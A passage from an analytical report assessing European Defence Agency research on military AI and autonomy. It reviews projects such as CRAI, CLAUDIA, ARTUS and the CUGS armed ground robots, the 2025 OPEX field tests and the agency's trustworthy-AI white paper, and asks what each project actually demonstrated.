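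More staff at the agency might help countries set up projects faster. It had 212 employees in 2025, and the first phase of its expansion involves 19 extra posts, according to Agence Europe's *European Defence Agency aims to have complete picture of its strengthening*. However, the posts may not go to long-term research, and extra staff in Brussels cannot make a national ministry decide faster. Delay is a particular problem for AI because the methods in a proposal may be out of date before the research begins.

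The agency does not appear to publish the share of its research money that goes to AI. The share cannot be calculated by adding up individual projects, because the agency gives values for only some of them and often gives a single figure for work on several subjects. For example, it gave a combined value of €21 million for three projects due to start in 2026, which cover both autonomous systems and quantum navigation. Even with a full list, one would have to decide how to count projects in which AI is only one component, such as a drone with image-recognition software.

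## The AI and autonomy projects and how to judge their results

The agency gives no total for AI, but it and its partners have described several projects in some detail. The descriptions mostly cover aims, partners and demonstrations. Few include measurements, so readers have to judge for themselves how much a demonstration proves.

The table shows four of the best-known projects. The EU funded ARTUS from its budget and the agency only managed it, so the project is not part of the agency's own research portfolio.

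| Project | Legal form | Countries | Budget | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAI | Category B | Germany, the Netherlands and Poland at launch | No public figure | Three years, planned from 2021 |
| CLAUDIA | Study from the agency's operational budget | All participating countries, through the general budget | No public figure | 2019–2023 |
| ARTUS | EU grant, managed by the agency | Partners from Germany, France and Austria | €1.5 million | February 2021–January 2023 |
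| CUGS | Category B | Italy, Belgium, Germany, Estonia, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Poland and Norway | €35.5 million | 2023–2026 |

### CRAI: radio and radar under electronic attack

CRAI investigated whether AI could help military radios and radars find free frequencies and keep working while an enemy jams them. Its planned output was a study, according to Shephard Media's *EDA turns its thoughts to cognitive radio and radar*. The partners would describe future military scenarios, adapt AI methods for monitoring the radio spectrum, and specify the requirements for a common system. Even if the project succeeded, the ministries would still have to pay someone to build the equipment.

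The German company HENSOLDT led the work. Its partners met in Ulm on 15 November 2022 to review the first stage, as the Polish company KenBIT reported in *Working meeting as part of the EDA's CRAI project in Ulm, Germany*. KenBIT lists eight participating organisations, all German or Polish. The Netherlands may have withdrawn or contributed without a Dutch contractor.

According to KenBIT's *Advances in CRAI project*, the company helped prepare the data, which included laboratory signals, jamming signals and transmissions from several models of military radio. Some of these transmissions came from working military networks, and some used frequency hopping, in which a radio keeps changing frequency to avoid interference. KenBIT also helped develop a tool that displays signal strength at each frequency, and the team used it to check the AI module.

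The recordings from real networks are a strength, because a model trained only on clean laboratory signals may fail in the field. However, an enemy will use other radios. To find out how well the model works on them, the researchers would have to leave some types of radio out of the training data and test the model on those. KenBIT does not mention such a test or give any accuracy figures. No final result seems to be public, possibly because the details would help an opponent.

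### CLAUDIA: analysing hybrid warfare

CLAUDIA studied how armed forces could use cloud computing and AI to analyse hybrid warfare. The Spanish company GMV led the work under a four-year contract. According to the European Defence Agency's project fact sheet, *CLAUDIA*, the project aimed to investigate several TBBs from the information and simulation groups, including the one on using AI and big data to improve information processing.

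The main product was SWAN, a prototype that shows an operator data on a map, placed where they originated. AI scans sources on subjects such as health, energy and social media, and alerts the operator to anything unusual. The operator can then compare sources, for instance to check whether a wave of false stories about power cuts coincides with real faults in the same region.

GMV presented the results in Brussels on 25 January 2024. GMV's *The EDA's CLAUDIA project comes to an end* (2024) lists demonstrations including AI services for soldiers in the field, a private 5G network and a wargaming tool. The study recommended offering SWAN to all member states for further testing, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Combat cloud*, which reprints the agency's own account.

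These demonstrations show that the parts of the software could work, but not that analysts reach better or faster conclusions with it, because the published accounts don't compare it with analysts' normal tools or give a false alarm rate. The fact sheet also lists gathering requirements from potential users as a future activity, although a prototype already existed. This suggests that the technology came before the military need.

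SWAN ran on Microsoft Azure, an American cloud service. The agency had pointed out that outside providers raise questions about security and dependence, so an armed force might have to move the software elsewhere before using it with classified data.

It is unclear whether anyone has adopted SWAN. The European Defence Agency's innovation hub, HEDI, ran a project on AI in wargaming in 2024 and tested AI decision support for air and missile defence in 2025. CLAUDIA also covered AI in wargaming, but the agency does not connect it to the HEDI wargaming project in its annual report.

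### ARTUS: a swarm of two robots

In May 2023 the agency reported the completion of ARTUS, a small swarm of ground robots that could carry loads or observe an area for an infantry platoon. The Preparatory Action on Defence Research, a Commission programme that preceded the European Defence Fund, funded the project. Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation led it with ONERA of France, Diehl Defence of Germany and charismaTec of Austria.

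One operator could control the whole swarm by setting a path or a pattern of movement. According to the European Defence Agency's *EDA-managed project develops demonstrator for intelligent swarm of robots* (2023), the robots avoided obstacles and each other, and the swarm could continue if one robot broke down or lost contact.

But the demonstrator had only two robots. If one fails, a single vehicle is left, so the project could test little of the coordination that a larger swarm would need. The agency's account leaves out how far the robots travelled and how often the operator had to step in.

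### Combat Unmanned Ground System

The agency's work on armed ground robots began with a study funded from its operational budget. Contractors completed it in August 2021. They set out what a ground combat robot would need and examined the legal, ethical and safety questions, according to Shephard Media's *Studies shape European thinking on AI*.

The Combat Unmanned Ground System project (CUGS) followed in 2023, although the agency had originally planned to run it from 2022 to 2024. It is the agency's largest research project on highly autonomous combat vehicles, and its budget is about six times the average for the agency's running and planned research projects. Italy leads the nine countries and the Italian company Leonardo leads the consortium, according to Polygon Journal's *New European Defence Agency project seeks to enhance CUGS*. Belgium's defence research institute paid for the Belgian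 academy's part, according to the Royal Military Academy's *Intelligent Combat Unmanned Ground Systems*. Category B funding usually works this way.

The partners did not set out to design a new vehicle. They developed modules to fit on existing ones, for three functions:

- navigation;
- communications, command and control;
- the management of weapons.

The European Defence Agency's *Combat Unmanned Ground System* divides the work into three phases. The partners first agreed on requirements and a common architecture. They then adapted the vehicles while developing the modules, and finally combined the two for demonstrations. The same document links CUGS to sixteen TBBs, from target recognition to navigation without satellite signals. So many links make it hard to tell which research priority the project was meant to satisfy.

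#### The Arctic trial

In February 2026 the partners held a ten-day trial on a snow-covered military range about 180 km north of Oslo. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) organised it. FFI and the company KONGSBERG contributed a weapon station and a drone radar, mounted on a THeMIS, a small tracked vehicle made by Milrem Robotics of Estonia.

FFI's *The European Defence Agency tested unmanned combat vehicles in Norway* is unusually open about what went wrong. Some vehicles and subsystems could not communicate with the system controlling the operation, so the engineers had to build "bridges" between them. David Kolden, who coordinated the trial, said even agreeing on terms took a lot of time because the partners understood the same words differently.

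Radio communication was another weakness. Interference disrupted it before the demonstration, even though nobody was trying to jam it. This is probably the most useful published finding about CUGS, because a vehicle that depends on a distant operator is much less useful when the connection fails, and an enemy would try to break that connection.

Lieutenant Colonel Sven Bjerke of FFI called the work a proof of concept and said combat use was still far away. Bjerke expects armed forces to use such vehicles first for logistics, surveillance and medical support. Bjerke thinks they are already good enough to carry supplies on fixed routes, but that crossing open terrain quickly enough to avoid prolonged exposure remains difficult.

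#### The final demonstration

The project ended with a larger demonstration in autumn 2026. Analisi Difesa's *Progetto CUGS* (2026), which reprints a statement by Leonardo, describes three simulated scenarios with a command post several kilometres away. The systems included:

- an Italian Lince vehicle with a Leonardo gun turret;
- a THeMIS with a French weapon system;
- Rheinmetall's Wiesel from Germany;
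- Patria's AMV from Finland;
- a Polish reconnaissance vehicle;
- a reconnaissance drone from Thales and loitering munitions from MBDA.

Each system had to reach and identify simulated threats. Leonardo reported that the systems could autonomously move and detect, track, classify and engage targets, and that the tests confirmed their "full interoperability".

That last claim needs some caution. Eight months earlier, the partners were still working to connect incompatible equipment. They may have solved the problem for the systems in the demonstration, but a new vehicle from another manufacturer might still need similar work. Leonardo's statement also doesn't report detection rates, failures or operator interventions, and the company has a commercial interest in the outcome.

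#### Who decides to fire

At launch, the partners said that a human would still make any decision to take lethal action. Leonardo calls its approach "human-in-the-loop", which usually means that a system cannot attack until a person approves the target. But Leonardo also says that operators supervised the systems constantly and could take control at any time, which sounds closer to "human on the loop", where the system may act unless a person stops it.

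The difference matters most when communication fails. A system that needs approval should then hold its fire, while one that only allows a veto might still fire. The published accounts do not explain what the CUGS vehicles would do, so anyone assessing the project should ask for the rule on lost contact and for evidence that the partners tested it.

### Other projects, including those from 2025 and 2026

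ARTINDET, a two-year European Defence Agency study completed in 2021, examined how AI could detect and track small, fast targets with cameras and radar. It found that AI significantly improved both technologies and recommended more research, according to the agency's *EDA study calls for stronger focus on AI supported detection* (2022).

A separate project, ATRIT, deals with AI-assisted target recognition for land vehicles. Janes reported that France, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Poland and Norway were taking part, with €2 million for an 18-month first phase. That phase was to define requirements for sharing and analysing data across different vehicles, including those already in service. ATRIT complements the earlier study well, but it is not clear that the project grew out of it.

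The European Defence Agency also reported these developments for 2025:

- **Air-to-air refuelling:** The first phase of a project on automatic refuelling ended after flight tests in Spain and Germany. The Steering Board approved a second phase, which aims for full autonomy.
- **Navigation:** A new project will develop low-power autonomous navigation for missions beyond the operator's line of sight. It will use passive sensors, which do not give away a vehicle's position by emitting signals.
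- **Swarms:** The first phase of a project on reconfigurable swarms of unmanned vehicles ended.
- **Drone design:** A new project will use AI to help design prototypes of stealth drones.
- **Space:** The ASSAI project will use a small group of satellites to monitor objects in orbit autonomously.

The refuelling project has the clearest evidence of progress, because it has flown and has approval for a second phase. For the other projects, the agency has mainly published aims, and it is too early to expect results from those that began in 2025.

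### The 2025 field tests in Italy

In June and July 2025 the agency held its first full operational experimentation campaign (OPEX) at two Italian Army sites near Rome. In these campaigns, soldiers and engineers try out existing systems in realistic conditions. This one focused on logistics, using drones and ground robots to move supplies.

ASDNews' *1st EU-Level OPEX Campaign Tests UAV and UGV Systems* (2025) lists six participating companies: Beyond Vision of Portugal, Altus LSA of Greece, Schiebel of Austria, Alysis of Spain, PIAP of Poland and ARX Robotics of Germany. Each system first had to pass acceptance tests, according to SoldierMod's *EDA tests autonomous systems ahead of operational experimentation campaign*. The campaign then began with individual systems and progressed to missions that combined air and ground vehicles.

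The European Defence Agency (2025) counted 18 systems, 333 missions and 280 hours of testing over five weeks, and put the total cost at €1.2 million. This is only about 3% of the CUGS budget, probably because the companies brought systems they had already developed. The main result was a guide to help governments buy autonomous logistics systems.

The number of missions is small for measuring reliability. If every mission succeeded and each used one system, the 18 systems would have completed about 18 missions each. Even with 18 successes and no failures, a system's true failure rate could be as high as 15%, at the 95% confidence level. The agency does not appear to have published how many missions succeeded or how often a person had to intervene.

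OPEX was therefore better suited to finding practical problems than to proving that a system is dependable. Its results can be put to use more directly than those of most research projects through its purchasing guide, though the guide's value depends on whether ministries follow it.

The European Defence Agency planned its next campaign for autumn 2026 in Portugal, where five companies would test loitering munitions, according to its *EDA names five finalists for loitering munition challenge* (2026). The agency had already helped governments complete a business case for buying such weapons together, so buyers may be waiting for the results.

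### Questions to ask about a result

An assessor can learn a lot about a project's results by asking what the partners actually demonstrated, whether they did so in a laboratory, a simulation or the field, what they compared it with, and whether anyone has taken the work further.

The table covers all but the third question. The readiness levels are estimates from the published descriptions, because the agency does not give a final level for these projects.

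| Project | What the partners demonstrated | Setting | Estimated TRL | Known next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAI | An AI module for analysing radio signals | Laboratory signals and recordings from real networks | 3–4 | None announced |
| CLAUDIA | Prototype analysis software | Workshop with a simulated scenario | 4 | Recommendation for more testing |
| ARTUS | Two cooperating robots | Final demonstration, location not given | 4–6 | None announced |
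| CUGS | Several armed vehicles and drones working together | Military ranges, with simulated threats | 5–6 | Possible second project on teaming |
| OPEX 2025 | Drones and robots moving supplies | Army test sites | 6–7 | Purchasing guide; new campaign in 2026 |

The third question is the hardest to answer because none of the five seems to have a public baseline, meaning a result for the method the new technology would replace. For CUGS, a good baseline would be the same vehicles under remote control. If one operator can supervise four autonomous vehicles but has to intervene every few minutes, the army may not need many fewer people. For CRAI, a good baseline would be an existing radio under the same jamming.

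Common test data would also make projects easier to compare. The agency's first AI Action Plan covered a shared EU data space that might provide such data, but the agency does not seem to have announced one that projects can use.

### The white paper on trustworthy AI

The European Defence Agency's white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (May 2025) gives assessors a longer list of things to check. The agency published it as "food for thought", and it is not binding. Defence ministries may use it as a reference for future research and will decide what to do with its recommendations.

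Ten of the paper's sixteen named authors work for companies, including Airbus, Thales, MBDA and Indra. Three come from the Italian and Romanian defence ministries, two from universities and one from the agency. Leonardo, which led CUGS, and GMV, which led CLAUDIA, also supplied contributors. The industry participants know the technology, but their employers would have to meet any rules based on the paper. The ministries at least received the text for approval before publication.

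The paper examines the trustworthiness of AI systems from their first requirements to their use, in terms of law, engineering, human factors and ethics. It deals with verification, validation and certification, which people often confuse. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it does what its users need. Certification is formal approval by an authority.

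The paper describes a "W-shaped" engineering process. Developers build and check a model on their own computers, then repeat the checks on the equipment that will run it, such as the computer inside a vehicle. The second round matters because a model may behave differently on slower hardware or with data from real sensors.

The paper also recommends a gradual move towards runtime assurance, which means monitoring a system while it operates and limiting it if it behaves unexpectedly. This would suit systems like those at OPEX, because a few hundred missions cannot cover every situation. Its other recommendations include a European register of military AI risks, a standard way to evaluate general-purpose AI, and shared testing facilities.

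The paper sets out human factors requirements and describes value-based engineering, a method for turning the values of the people affected into design requirements. For CUGS, this would mean checking how many vehicles one operator can supervise, what information the operator sees, and whether the operator has enough time to refuse an attack.

No project seems to have published an assessment based on the white paper. CUGS started two years before the white paper appeared, so it is understandable that it lacks one. Leaving out the assessment would be harder to justify for projects starting in 2026, and a ministry could require one in the project agreement.

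### How failure shows

The agency rarely announces that a project has failed. More often the partners hold a final workshop, describe the results as promising, and publish nothing further.

In defence research, a lack of published results is hard to interpret. The public evidence on CRAI stops before the final result, but the project may have produced a valuable report that only the contributing ministries can read. An official from one of these countries can ask for it.

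The lack of a follow-on project is a stronger warning, especially when the original study recommended one. But new funding does not prove success either, because a consortium can move from one research grant to the next without an army buying anything. One example from the Commission's separate programmes is iMUGS, another project on unmanned ground vehicles. Its successor, iMUGS2, began in November 2025 with 29 partners from 15 countries. Kemp (2026), in *Trans-European iMUGS2 uncrewed systems programme set for three-day exercise in 2028*, reported that the partners are already considering an iMUGS3, although the final exercise of iMUGS2 will not take place until 2028.

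The best evidence of a project's success is that an armed force uses the result, pays for further trials or specifies it in a purchase. For CUGS, Bjerke said industry and potential customers would have to finance the next stage. The first sign of success may well be an order for the navigation module on an unarmed supply vehicle, long before any army buys the complete combat system.
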